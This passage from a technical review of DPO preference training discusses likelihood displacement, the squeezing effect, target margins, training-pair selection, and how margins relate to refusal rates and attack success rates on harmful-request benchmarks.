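For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of risk called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_w be the sum of the model's hidden representations at each position of the preferred response, and H_l the same sum for the dispreferred one. Then

CHES = H_w · H_l − (length of H_w)²

This has the same form as the condition for entanglement, with hidden representations in place of gradients, and it takes only one pass over the dataset to compute. The derivation replaces a set of coefficients, which depend on the model's predictions, with 1. On average, more than 69% of them were positive, so the approximation is rough.

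The score still worked well in tests. Razin and colleagues ranked UltraFeedback pairs by score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its preferred responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor a comparison of only the last hidden representations predicted the falls.

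The CHES score depends partly on response length. If every hidden representation were the same vector of length 1, the score would equal the preferred response's length times the difference in lengths (dispreferred minus preferred). One of the highest-scoring pairs for Llama-3-8B had a preferred response of 210 tokens and a dispreferred one of 425, for which this formula gives about +45,000. One of the lowest-scoring pairs had a 508-token recipe as the preferred response and a 16-token non-answer as the dispreferred one, which gives about −250,000. Real representations differ, but over 99% of the inner products between them were positive in that model, so length still strongly affects the score. A normalized version of the score divides by the lengths and would be zero for both pairs if all the representations were identical.

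### Training to refuse, and refusing less

The same paper contains the most direct evidence that a widening margin can accompany less safe behavior. Razin and colleagues used two models that already had some safety training, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model generated two responses to each of about 370 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal, and refusals were always preferred. When both responses had the same label, a reward model chose the preferred one.

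One pass of DPO over these pairs reduced the loss, but the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Refusals fell similarly on the held-out prompts. The usual trade-off between helpfulness and safety can't explain this, because nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness.

In more than 70% of pairs, both responses were refusals. For example, Llama had declined twice, in almost the same words, to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but it wrote the email after training. Training on only the pairs with two refusals, or only the pairs with two non-refusals, also lowered refusal rates, which supports the idea that the similarity between paired responses caused the drop.

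Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalized CHES scores, roughly 18 pairs, prevented the fall. Most of these pairs contained one refusal and one non-refusal. Razin and colleagues also tried adding a likelihood term, which directly rewards the model for making the preferred response likely, and training on "gold" pairs of human-labeled responses from other models.

| Training | Preferred log-probability, Gemma | Preferred log-probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
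|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO, filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose |
| DPO with likelihood term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Didn't fall, but gained less than with filtering |
| DPO, gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Didn't fall |

The second row is the most informative. After filtering, the models refused more often even though the preferred refusals still became far less likely, by a factor of e^46 for Gemma. The probability presumably moved to other refusals. So the size of the displacement is a poor measure of safety unless we also know which responses became more likely.

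The high learning rates probably made the harm worse. For each dataset, the researchers chose the largest rate that kept training stable. On the unfiltered pairs, this was 50 times the rate in their UltraFeedback tests and five times the rate for the gold pairs. The filtered runs used the same rate as the unfiltered ones, so a lower learning rate doesn't explain their success, though they also involved much less training, with one pass over 18 pairs instead of 370. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. IPO produced the same pattern, so its finite target margin didn't prevent the harm.

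### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a second cause besides similarity between the responses, which is pushing down a response that was already unlikely. If four possible next tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes down only the last, the gradient lowers that token's score and raises each of the others in proportion to its current probability. The most likely token's score therefore rises most. After a step of size 1, the probabilities are 80%, 14%, 5.6% and 0.2%. The most likely token has gained 10 percentage points. Less than one of those points came from the token that training pushed down, and the rest came from the two middle tokens, which training didn't target.

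Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They proved for a simple classifier that the most likely option always gains probability, and observed that the others lose more when the distribution is already concentrated or the rejected option is very unlikely. Both conditions are common in DPO on responses that people or other models wrote, since the model being trained would rarely produce them itself.

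Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in small Pythia and Qwen models, with 5,000 training pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. During DPO, the log-probabilities of the preferred response, the dispreferred response and paraphrases of both all declined. To find where the probability had gone, they took the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The tokens don't form a text the model would generate, because each one continues the preferred response rather than the most likely tokens before it. But the rise shows that the model put much more probability on its top tokens, whether or not they were good. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could be why some models start repeating phrases.

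Their remedy is to fine-tune on both responses before DPO, so that the dispreferred one is more likely when DPO starts to lower its probability. With ChatGPT as judge, the resulting model's answers beat the baseline's 47% of the time before DPO and 69% after four passes. With Claude as judge, the figure rose from 47% to 60%. This makes sense for chat data, where the dispreferred answer is often decent, but with safety data it would mean first teaching the model to write the harmful answers.

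*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy model to show what happens over a long training run. The model has four prompts and ten responses, two of which never appear in the preference data. The preferred responses became more likely at first, then less likely, as probability shifted to the two unseen responses. The decline was mildest when the preferred and dispreferred responses both started out fairly likely, as they would if the model had written them itself. Yan and colleagues attribute the decline to DPO's gradient, which becomes far larger with respect to the dispreferred response's probability than with respect to the preferred one's. Much of that imbalance comes from measuring the gradient against probabilities, since DPO's gradients with respect to the two log-probabilities are equal in size.

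In the refusal experiment, refusal rates collapsed even though the response pairs came from the models being trained, so the advice to train on a model's own responses needs qualifying. Sampling from the model avoids very unlikely responses, but when the model mostly refuses, it also produces pairs of near-identical refusals.

### When displacement matters, and what limits it

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the one that loses it, and catastrophic when they are much worse, for instance opposite in meaning. They don't claim that catastrophic displacement always occurs, and they point out that DPO has improved many models. Any particular wording of a good answer is so unlikely to begin with that making it less likely does no harm if an equivalent wording takes its place.

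Some declines in a preferred response's probability are correct. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO raises a response's probability if its true chance of winning a comparison exceeds the chance the model implies, and otherwise lowers it. If people prefer a response 60% of the time but the model implies 90%, the response's probability should fall, even though most annotators preferred it. Training against bad responses may also help on unfamiliar data. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the two halves of the DPO update and finds that, out of distribution, the push toward preferred responses guides training early and the push against dispreferred ones guides it later.

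A likelihood term limits displacement by increasing the loss when the preferred response becomes less likely. Suppose the loss for the worked pair also includes 0.1 times the negative log-probability of the preferred response. The fall in log-probability from −40 to −45 then adds 0.5 to the loss, which nearly cancels the 0.53 reduction in DPO loss from widening the margin from 0 to 1.7. A later section describes a study in which such a term kept the probability of preferred responses steady. In the refusal experiment, though, it increased refusals less than filtering did, perhaps because it supports only one particular refusal and doesn't control where the rest of the probability goes.

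*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven works from 2024 and 2025 that report DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both responses toward zero. In models that handle both images and text, *ACPO* (2026) found that the average implicit reward of preferred responses rose at first under DPO, then dropped markedly after about 1,000 steps. Its remedy weakens the link between the two responses, so that most of the pressure falls on the dispreferred one. This kept the reward of preferred responses steady and slightly widened the margin, so a wide margin is possible without making preferred responses less likely.

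There is less evidence on refusals. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still illustrates the danger with the 2024 result for Gemma-2B-IT. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the squeezing effect to directions in which the loss curves steeply, and tests its remedy on Pythia-2.8B, Mistral-7B and the same Gemma model. The evidence that displacement can make a model less safe therefore still comes mainly from two small 2024 models, trained on a few hundred prompts at a high learning rate.

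## Controlled experiments that vary the margin

The direct way to learn what a margin does is to change it, retrain the model and compare the results. Some researchers add a target margin to the loss, either fixed or different for each pair. Others keep the loss unchanged and choose training pairs by their data gap.

Most of these experiments evaluate the trained model on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 chat prompts. A judge model, usually a version of GPT-4, compares the trained model's answer to each prompt with a fixed opponent's. The raw win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model wins, with a standard error of up to 1.9 points. Because judges favor long answers, a length-controlled win rate estimates what the raw rate would be if both answers were equally long. Below, "win rate" alone means the length-controlled figure.

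### Fixed target margins

In 2023, Meta tested target margins on the explicit reward models for Llama 2. Its annotators had rated how much better the preferred response was, and the target grew with that rating, from zero for a negligible difference up to 1 in one version and 3 in another. On held-out pairs, the helpfulness model ranked 62.5% correctly without targets, 63.0% with the smaller ones and 62.9% with the larger ones. The larger targets helped most on pairs where annotators rated one response significantly better, raising accuracy from 79.1% without targets to 80.7%, and did not help on pairs they rated nearly equal.

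SimPO, the method of Meng and colleagues, uses one target for every pair:

loss = −log σ( β × per-token lead − γ )

The per-token lead is the preferred response's average log-probability per token minus the dispreferred one's. When Meng and colleagues raised the target margin γ, ranking accuracy kept improving, but the win rate rose and then fell. Ranking accuracy therefore peaked at a larger γ than the win rate did.

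A γ that is far too large can ruin a model. In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-2.8B with SimPO, once on data with small gaps between the paired responses and once on data with large gaps, and had GPT-4 judge the answers.

| Data | Beta | Win rate, γ = 6 | γ = 3 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gaps | 2 | 3.2% | 46.9% | 49.5% |
| Large gaps | 10 | 31.5% | 30.7% | 30.2% |

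Fan and colleagues conclude that small-gap data is much more sensitive to γ. But β also differs between the rows, and the lead SimPO requires is γ/β, which is 3, 1.5 and 0.5 in the small-gap row and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the large-gap row. A lead of 3 makes the preferred response's tokens typically about 20 times as likely as the dispreferred one's, while a lead of 0.6 makes them 1.8 times as likely. None of the large-gap runs required a lead as large as the small-gap run that failed, and they might have failed too if they had.

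The best beta also depends on the data. A small beta gives the model more freedom to move away from the reference model, which hurt performance when the gaps were large. In earlier DPO results that Fan and colleagues reproduce, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 43% to 33% on small-gap data but raised it from 7% to 31% on large-gap data.

### A target for each pair

SA-DPO bases each pair's target on how much its two responses differ in meaning. Other methods base it on the model's current margins, and they differ in which pairs get larger targets.

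In γ-PO, Sun and colleagues give larger targets to pairs whose margins are already wide, on the theory that those labels are the most trustworthy, and smaller ones to ambiguous pairs. They report an average improvement of 4.4% over other methods on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. AMaPO, the method of Deng and colleagues, does almost the reverse. It starts from SimPO and removes the target for any pair whose margin is above the average of its training batch. For the rest, let m be the pair's margin, μ the batch average and s the standard deviation. Then

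target = β e^k, where k = μ (μ − m) / s

When beta is 3, about the best value tested, and the margins have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, a pair with a margin of −1 gets a target of 8.2. A pair at 0.9 gets 3.2, and a pair at 1.1 gets zero. The target therefore jumps from zero to more than 3 when a pair's margin falls below the average. The rule also works as intended only if the average is positive. If the average is negative, as it may be early in training, the pairs above it get the targets.

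SimPO is the right comparison, because the two methods differ only in the target.

| SimPO / AMaPO (%) | Win rate | Raw win rate | Ranking, same source | Ranking, new prompts and responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 22.0 / 26.4 | 20.3 / 21.4 | 78.1 / 77.3 | 76.3 / 76.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 44.7 / 46.1 | 40.5 / 41.3 | 84.5 / 84.0 | 93.2 / 94.3 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 21.5 / 24.3 | 20.8 / 20.6 | 78.0 / 79.3 | 75.9 / 83.0 |
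| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 32.1 / 34.5 | 34.8 / 35.1 | 81.4 / 82.9 | 85.6 / 90.9 |

On the Mistral models, AMaPO improved out-of-distribution ranking by 5 to 7 points while improving ranking on familiar data by less than 2. A better-designed target can apparently help a model generalize. But this result supports moving effort from easy pairs to hard ones, not widening margins in general, and on the Llama models the gain was about a point or less. The test sets also aren't all harder than the training data. With new prompts and responses from a familiar source, every method ranked more pairs correctly than it did in distribution.

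Deng and colleagues also used RM-Bench, a test that includes pairs in which the better response has the worse style. DPO ranked 13 to 19% of these pairs correctly, SimPO 18 to 24% and AMaPO 16 to 25%. Guessing would give 50%. All three methods had trained the models to rely heavily on style, and target margins only slightly reduced this reliance.

AMaPO gives well-ranked pairs no target in order to prevent overfitting, but this choice lowered win rates on one model. When Deng and colleagues put the targets back, the win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 46.1% to 48.6%, and its raw win rate rose from 41.3% to 45.0%. However, its score on MT-Bench, a test with multi-turn conversations, fell from 7.2 to 6.7. For the base model, putting the targets back lowered the win rate from 26.3% to 22.3%.

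ξ-DPO puts the margin on a fixed scale, much as boosting does. Let a_w and a_l be the average log-probabilities per token of the preferred and dispreferred responses. Then

ratio margin = (a_w − a_l) / |a_w + a_l|

The ratio margin always lies between −1 and 1. If the averages are −0.5 and −1.5, it is 0.5. The target, ξ, is a high percentile of the model's ratio margins on the training pairs before training. Pairs that have passed the target barely affect the loss.

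The choice of percentile matters a lot. Fan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs labeled by ArmoRM, a strong reward model. The win rate was 57.5% with ξ at the 95th percentile (0.35), but 19.2% at the 99.9th, below the model's 24.0% before preference training. At the 99.9th percentile, the model had also begun to repeat itself. When they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on pairs labeled by a weaker reward model, the win rate was higher at the 99.9th percentile than at the 95th (33.2% against 29.3%).

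Their explanation is that a strong reward model can separate responses of similar quality, so the margins are narrowly spread and need a milder target. The percentiles they report don't support this. In the dataset where training collapsed, 90% of pairs started with ratio margins between −0.26 and 0.35. In another dataset for the same Llama model, labeled by a weaker reward model, the range was −0.28 to 0.33. There, a target of 0.90 gave a win rate of 47.1%, better than SimPO's 43.8%. So very high targets had opposite results on two datasets with almost the same spread. Label quality may explain the difference, but so might chance, since there was only one run of each.

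Fan and colleagues also tried a loss that pulls a margin back once it has passed the target. The win rate fell from 57.5% to 21.7%, as preferred responses lost reward and dispreferred ones gained it. IPO also pulls margins back but reached 40.6% on the same data, so the practice isn't always this harmful. Still, leaving margins alone once they pass the target looks safer than pulling them back.

Chittepu and colleagues tested their method of comparing preferences, DPO-PoP, on UltraFeedback. It beat plain DPO, DPO with a fixed target and DPO with targets taken from the actual ratings. They also found a trade-off between ranking and writing. A model can rank more accurately by getting more weak preferences right but fewer strong ones, and its answers then get worse. For example, if training corrects ten pairs that differ by 0.2 points in quality but reverses five that differ by 3, the model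 ranks five more pairs correctly but gains only 2 points of quality and loses 15. They therefore propose two ways of sampling the comparisons, one for better ranking and one for better writing.

The RMO paper also reports gains, from a method that rewards wide margins directly. Papers have therefore reported improvements from giving the largest targets to the widest margins, from giving them to the narrowest, and from widening margins generally. These can't all be the best policy for the same model and data, and some of the improvement probably comes from careful tuning of the new method in each paper.

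### Choosing pairs by what is left to learn

Advice on selecting training pairs is just as contradictory. Some studies recommend pairs with large data gaps because their labels are clear, and others recommend pairs with small margins because the model still has something to learn from them. Huang and colleagues explain how both can be right. In the ideal solution to DPO, a pair's reward margin equals the true difference in reward between its responses. If the data gap measures that difference correctly, what remains to be learned is the data gap minus the margin the model already has. Their score is therefore

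score = |data gap| − |current margin|

Because DPO's margins all start at zero, they use SimPO's margin instead.

One of their pairs asks whether Tabasco sauce and hot sauce are the same. The data gap is 6.9 and the model's margin is 6.3, for a score of 0.6. In another pair, the user proposes a word game and both responses agree to play. The data gap is 0.7 and the size of the margin is 0.8, for a score of −0.1. A rule that favors large data gaps would choose the first pair, and a rule that favors small margins would choose the second. Both scores are below the dataset's average of about 1.3, so neither pair is very valuable by this measure.

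Taking absolute values hides that the model's margin on the word-game pair is −0.8, meaning that it prefers the response marked as worse. With signs included, the pair would score 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5. Huang and colleagues drop the signs on purpose, because strong disagreement between the model and the label often means that the label is wrong. Their example of a wrong answer that the outside reward model favored scores 11.7 with signs and only 0.7 without. The drawback is that a pair the model ranks backwards can look as if the model has nothing left to learn from it. This is harmless for word games but would be a serious omission for a dangerous request.

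They tested the score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9b-it, training each with SimPO on the 40% of its dataset that scored highest, about 24,000 pairs. Selecting by score improved the win rate by 2.5 and 6.2 points over a random 40%, and it also beat selecting by data gap or by margin alone. Every subset was the same size, so the amount of data can't explain these gains. The score needs tuning, because its two quantities have different scales, and the researchers chose the weight between them separately for different datasets.

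In a further experiment, the model rewrote existing prompts to produce new training data, and the benefit was smaller with DPO. The table shows Arena-Hard results after adding 10,000 pairs to a starting set of 10,000.

| Added pairs | Llama, DPO | Llama, SimPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More UltraFeedback prompts, unselected | 35.0% | 28.5% | 56.4% | 53.5% |
| New prompts, largest data gap | 31.4% | 32.6% | 56.0% | 61.0% |
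| New prompts, highest score | 35.4% | 34.6% | 56.6% | 60.9% |

The selected pairs added 6 or 7 points with SimPO but less than half a point with DPO. With DPO, choosing pairs by data gap alone gave the Llama model a lower score than adding ordinary prompts did.

Huang and colleagues also prove that choosing pairs this way speeds up training in a simplified model that learns a separate number for each of K possible responses. An update on a random pair multiplies the squared error by 1 − 1/K on average, while an update on the pair with the most left to learn multiplies it by at most 1 − 2/K. With ten responses, halving the squared error takes about 6.6 random updates or at most 3.1 chosen ones. Both methods reach the same solution, so the proof is about training speed, not how well the final model generalizes. It also assumes that the true rewards are known.

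### When a wide margin marks a clean label

*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) gives the opposite advice, to choose pairs with both a large data gap and a large reward margin, and also reports gains. The advice conflicts mostly because the two papers define the margin differently. Huang's margin comes from a model that has had no preference training on the data, so a wide margin means there is little left to learn. In *Less is More*, the margin comes from a small model that has just had DPO on 2,000 random pairs from the dataset, so a wide margin means the label agrees with the pattern in the rest of the data.

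Their method, BeeS, turns each measure into a probability that the label is correct and combines the two. If both measures give 80%, the combined probability is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 94%. If one gives 80% and the other 10%, it is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) = 31%, so a pair needs support from both. The researchers selected 2,000 pairs in various ways from three datasets and trained Llama-3.2-3B on each selection. GPT-4 judged the answers, with no control for length.

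| Raw win rate (%) | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Largest data gap | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Data gap near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| Most negative data gap | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Largest margin | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| BeeS | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| Full dataset | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Pairs with large data gaps helped a lot on two datasets. On HH-RLHF they did 2 points worse than random pairs, but that difference is well within the noise with 400 test prompts. Pairs with large margins helped on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback but did badly on summaries. Neither the data gap nor the margin is reliable alone, and the two were only weakly correlated.

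The row for negative data gaps is the most relevant to overfitting. In these pairs, the outside reward model prefers the response marked as worse, so many of the labels are probably wrong. Deng, Zhong and colleagues found that the training loss fell about as fast on pairs with strongly negative gaps as on pairs with strongly positive ones. The margins therefore grew about as readily when training was making the model worse as when it was making it better, and a developer watching only the training metrics could not have told the two apart.

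On Reddit summaries, part of the benefit of selection may come from training on less data, since 2,000 random pairs beat the full dataset by almost 10 points. But when the researchers trained Llama-3-8B on 6,000 pairs, random subsets did worse than the full dataset in all four settings. Subsets of the same size with the largest data gaps beat the random ones in all four, by 3.5 to 9.5 points, and BeeS did better still. With the larger Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, the win rate was 50.2% after training on a BeeS subset and 50.0% after training on the full dataset.

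### How bad should the bad response be?

Selecting pairs from an existing dataset changes which prompts the model sees. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, avoided this by keeping the prompts and changing only the responses. They sampled 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, scored them with ArmoRM, and picked seven: the best, the worst, the one nearest the mean, and those nearest one and two standard deviations above and below it. They then used DPO to train four different starting models separately on each of the 21 possible pairings, for 84 runs in all.

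They repeated part of the experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 responses per prompt, always using the best of the 400 as the preferred response.

| Dispreferred response | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Two standard deviations above the mean | 28.4% |
| One above | 42.3% |
| Mean | 48.2% |
| One below | 48.3% |
| Two below | 49.1% |
| Worst of 400 | 42.0% |

Among the experiments on data gaps, this one changes the fewest other things. The win rate rises steeply as the gap widens from very small to moderate, stays nearly flat over a broad middle range, and falls by 7 points at the widest gap. With 200 responses, the drop is similar, from 48.1% to 43.1%. Results on the other three models are broadly similar, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

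Training on the best and worst responses produced the lowest loss of the six pairings that Xiao and colleagues tracked, but not the best model. They call this overfitting. They argue that the gap between the best and worst scores grows roughly like √(log n) with the number of samples n, so the DPO loss saturates and leaves little to learn. But their argument substitutes the reward model's scores for the implicit rewards in the DPO loss, and those implicit rewards all start at zero. A simpler possibility is that the worst of 400 responses has some gross defect, such as broken formatting, which a model can learn to avoid without learning much else.

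Their practical recipe uses the best of many responses as the preferred one and the worst of five as the dispreferred one. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for two standard deviations below the mean. For normally distributed scores, it is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below, but results vary little across the middle of the table, which suggests that the difference hardly matters. The recipe reached a win rate of 49.1% with 400 samples per prompt. Meng and colleagues had already reported 48.2% for DPO on the same model with five samples per prompt, so the extra sampling improved the result little.

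*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, published in November 2026, reports experiments run in 2024 that varied the minimum score gap between paired responses. GPT-4o scored several responses to each prompt from 0 to 6, and the researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with three rounds of DPO on pairs whose scores differed by at least the minimum.

| Minimum gap | Pairs | Average score of dispreferred response | Win rate |
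|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.1% |

The win rate hardly moved while the number of pairs fell by a factor of 82. At 32 pairs per update, one pass over the smallest set (1,815 pairs) takes about 57 updates, and one over the largest takes about 4,650. Surprisingly few updates were enough to improve on the original model's 31.7%. Pairs with large gaps may contribute far more each, or a small amount of training may bring most of the available gain whichever pairs are used. The sweep can't distinguish these explanations because it has no run with 1,815 random pairs.

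### What changes along with the margin

A target margin raises the weight on each update, so it also acts like a higher learning rate. For a pair with a margin of zero, a target of 1.5 has the same effect as a learning rate 64% higher. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, the two learning rates tested gave win rates 5 to 10 points apart against one opponent, while the whole range of minimum gaps moved the win rate by 2.4 points. The training scripts also mattered more than the gap, since a separate set of runs with the same minimum gap of 2 reached 43.9% instead of 37.7%.

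Much of the reported improvement also depends on length correction. Here is ξ-DPO's lead over plain DPO in the four settings that Fan and colleagues tested.

| Lead of ξ-DPO over DPO (points) | Win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, weaker labels | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ArmoRM labels | 5.6 | −0.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 12.9 | 18.6 |

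In three of the four settings, the judge chose ξ-DPO's answers about as often as DPO's, and ξ-DPO's advantage appeared only after the adjustment for length. AMaPO's raw win rates were also within about a point of SimPO's. Avoiding needless length is an improvement, but it is not the same as giving better answers.

Luck can also produce apparent gains. If 20 methods are equally good and each measured win rate has an independent standard error of 1.7 points, the highest-scoring one will land about 3 points above its true win rate on average. That is as large as many of the gains reported for new losses. Testing each method against DPO at the usual 5% threshold gives about a 64% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent. A 2026 comparison of 20 DPO variants reportedly found none that beat plain DPO after correction for multiple tests.

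Almost all of these results also depend on one model judging another's answers. In the November 2026 study, GPT-4o supplied example answers, scored the training responses, judged the outcome and served as one of the opponents, so some of the gain may come only from answers resembling GPT-4o's. Tasks with checkable answers avoid this problem. On Spider, a test of writing database queries that a program can run, Fan and colleagues measured 51.0% accuracy before preference training, 68.7% after SimPO and 69.0% after ξ-DPO. The choice between the two kinds of target margin therefore made almost no difference on this test.

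These benchmarks mostly reward helpful answers to ordinary requests. HH-RLHF also includes conversations about harmful requests, but Deng, Zhong and colleagues report a single win rate for all of its test prompts. A model could raise that rate by being more helpful without refusing more dangerous requests.

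## Safety tests on prompts unlike the training data

Attack success rates on harmful requests from new sources measure out-of-distribution safety far more directly than chat benchmarks do. The usual training set for such tests is PKU-SafeRLHF, whose annotators marked which response in each pair was more helpful, which was safer, and whether each was safe. Two 2026 papers report opposite relationships between margins and safety in models trained on this data and tested on other collections of harmful requests.

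### Wider margins, slightly less safety

Safety training often works on familiar requests and fails on others. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, suspect that this happens because a model overfits whichever response in a pair it understands better. They measure understanding by how much the prompt reduces the model's average uncertainty about the next token of a response. If the average is 2.0 without the prompt and 1.4 with it, the score is 0.6. They call this score mutual information. It reflects how much the prompt helps the model predict text, which is narrower than comprehension.

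The researchers scored both responses in each of 20,000 pairs, half of which had harmful prompts. The safe response tended to score higher on harmful prompts, but the dispreferred response tended to score higher on harmless ones. They then split the pairs at the median difference between the two responses' scores, keeping the share of harmful prompts the same in both halves, and ran ordinary DPO on each half.

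The margin grew wider on the unbalanced half, where the two scores were far apart. But Mistral-7B was safer after training on the balanced half, by 1.28 points on StrongReject, a set of plainly harmful requests, and by 4 points on the unsafe prompts in XSTest. Qwen2-7B showed a similar pattern.

These differences amount to 4 of StrongReject's 313 prompts and 8 of XSTest's 200 unsafe ones, so chance could easily produce them. The two halves also contain different pairs. A short refusal and a long, detailed harmful answer probably differ in score and are easy for training to separate, so the margin may have grown faster on the unbalanced half because its pairs were easier. The experiment shows that a wider training margin doesn't guarantee a safer model, but it doesn't show that the margin did any harm.

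The remedy that Zhao and colleagues propose, B-DPO, multiplies each implicit reward by a weight:

loss = −log σ(λ_w r_w − λ_l r_l)

B-DPO, from Zhao and colleagues, gives the response with the higher score the smaller weight. At their chosen setting, scores of 1.0 for the preferred response and 0.5 for the dispreferred one give weights of 0.52 and 1.48. Another factor keeps the overall strength of each update the same as in DPO. B-DPO raised the share of safe answers on StrongReject from 84.0% to 92.0% for Qwen2-7B, from 70.3% to 73.5% for Mistral-7B and from 78.9% to 85.6% for Vicuna-7B. Zhao and colleagues plotted margins only for the two halves of the data, so these gains can't be traced to narrower margins.

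One of their control runs may show how much scores vary by chance. It used the strength factor without the weights and scored 86.6% on StrongReject, 2.6 points above DPO. With both weights at 1, the factor is also 1 and the loss is plain DPO. So unless that run kept the weights inside the factor, it was a second DPO run, and the two runs differed by twice as much as the two halves of the data did.

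### Wider margins, much more safety

In *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) changed the loss and kept the data fixed. They suspect that safety training is fragile when a small change to the model's weights can sharply raise the loss. They therefore use a method, ShaPO, to find weights in flat regions of the loss surface.

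ShaPO first trains a simple classifier to tell safe responses from unsafe ones using the model's internal representations, then selects the 1% of neurons that align best with the classifier. In the paper's tests, fewer than 0.5% of neurons accounted for over 80% of the worst-case rise in loss. On every fifth training step, ShaPO shifts the selected weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the unshifted model. ShaPO-T does this with preference labels. ShaPO-R replaces the labels with probabilities from a reward model trained to detect harm.

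The table gives the average attack success rate for four models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF and tested on harmful requests from four other collections. Two judge models evaluated the responses.

| Attack success rate (%) | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.27 | 23.02 | 46.46 | 52.30 |
| DPO | 22.85 | 14.39 | 8.58 | 41.21 |
| IPO | 20.42 | 14.00 | 8.45 | 42.58 |
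| cDPO | 30.70 | 21.26 | 19.12 | 41.90 |
| rDPO | 3.97 | 3.18 | 3.27 | 39.67 |
| Dr.DPO | 2.09 | 1.05 | 1.20 | 23.90 |
| ShaPO-T | 1.37 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 7.71 |
| ShaPO-R | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 6.91 |

The paper's appendix plots the margin on the training pairs for all four models, and it consistently grew most with the ShaPO methods. So the models with the widest margins here were also the safest on requests from outside the training data.

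IPO did about as well as DPO, despite its finite target margin. The difference was 2.4 points on LLaMA-3-8B, less than half a point on two other models, and 1.4 points in DPO's favor on Pythia. One possible reason is that the learning rate was too low for the target to matter. It was 5 × 10⁻⁷, about a tenth of the rate the B-DPO study used for Qwen2-7B. In the two-response model of training, IPO limits the likelihood gap only later in a run.

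The rows for cDPO and rDPO are more informative, because these methods treat noisy labels in opposite ways. Suppose both assume 10% of labels are wrong. cDPO is DPO with label smoothing, so its push toward a wider margin starts at 0.4 and reaches zero at a margin of 2.2. rDPO subtracts the loss for the flipped label where cDPO adds it, then rescales the result. Its push starts at 0.63 and never falls below 0.125. cDPO was less safe than DPO on all four models, while rDPO was safer on all four and much safer on three.

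That pattern favors wide margins, but pushing harder for a wide margin also has an effect similar to raising the learning rate. If DPO was undertrained in these runs, training it longer or at a higher learning rate might have closed much of the gap with rDPO without changing the loss.

### What made ShaPO safe

Yang and colleagues also tested the parts of ShaPO separately on LLaMA-3-8B. Averaging their two judges gives these attack success rates:

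| Added to the loss | Starting from DPO | Starting from Dr.DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.85% | 2.09% |
| Flattening | 20.22% | 1.37% |
| Reward model | 12.18% | 1.30% |
| Reward model and flattening | 11.12% | 0.70% |

(The 1.37% is the main result for ShaPO-T, which presumably builds on Dr.DPO, since flattening plain DPO reached only 20.22%.)

Most of the difference between DPO and ShaPO-R comes from switching to Dr.DPO, an earlier method that trains less on pairs whose labels look wrong. In a batch with one pair at a margin of 2 and another at −2, DPO weights the second about seven times as heavily as the first, while Dr.DPO in its standard setting weights them equally. Flattening the loss helped in every comparison, but by at most 2.6 points. The reward model added outside information, because its developers had trained it on PKU-SafeRLHF's safety labels.

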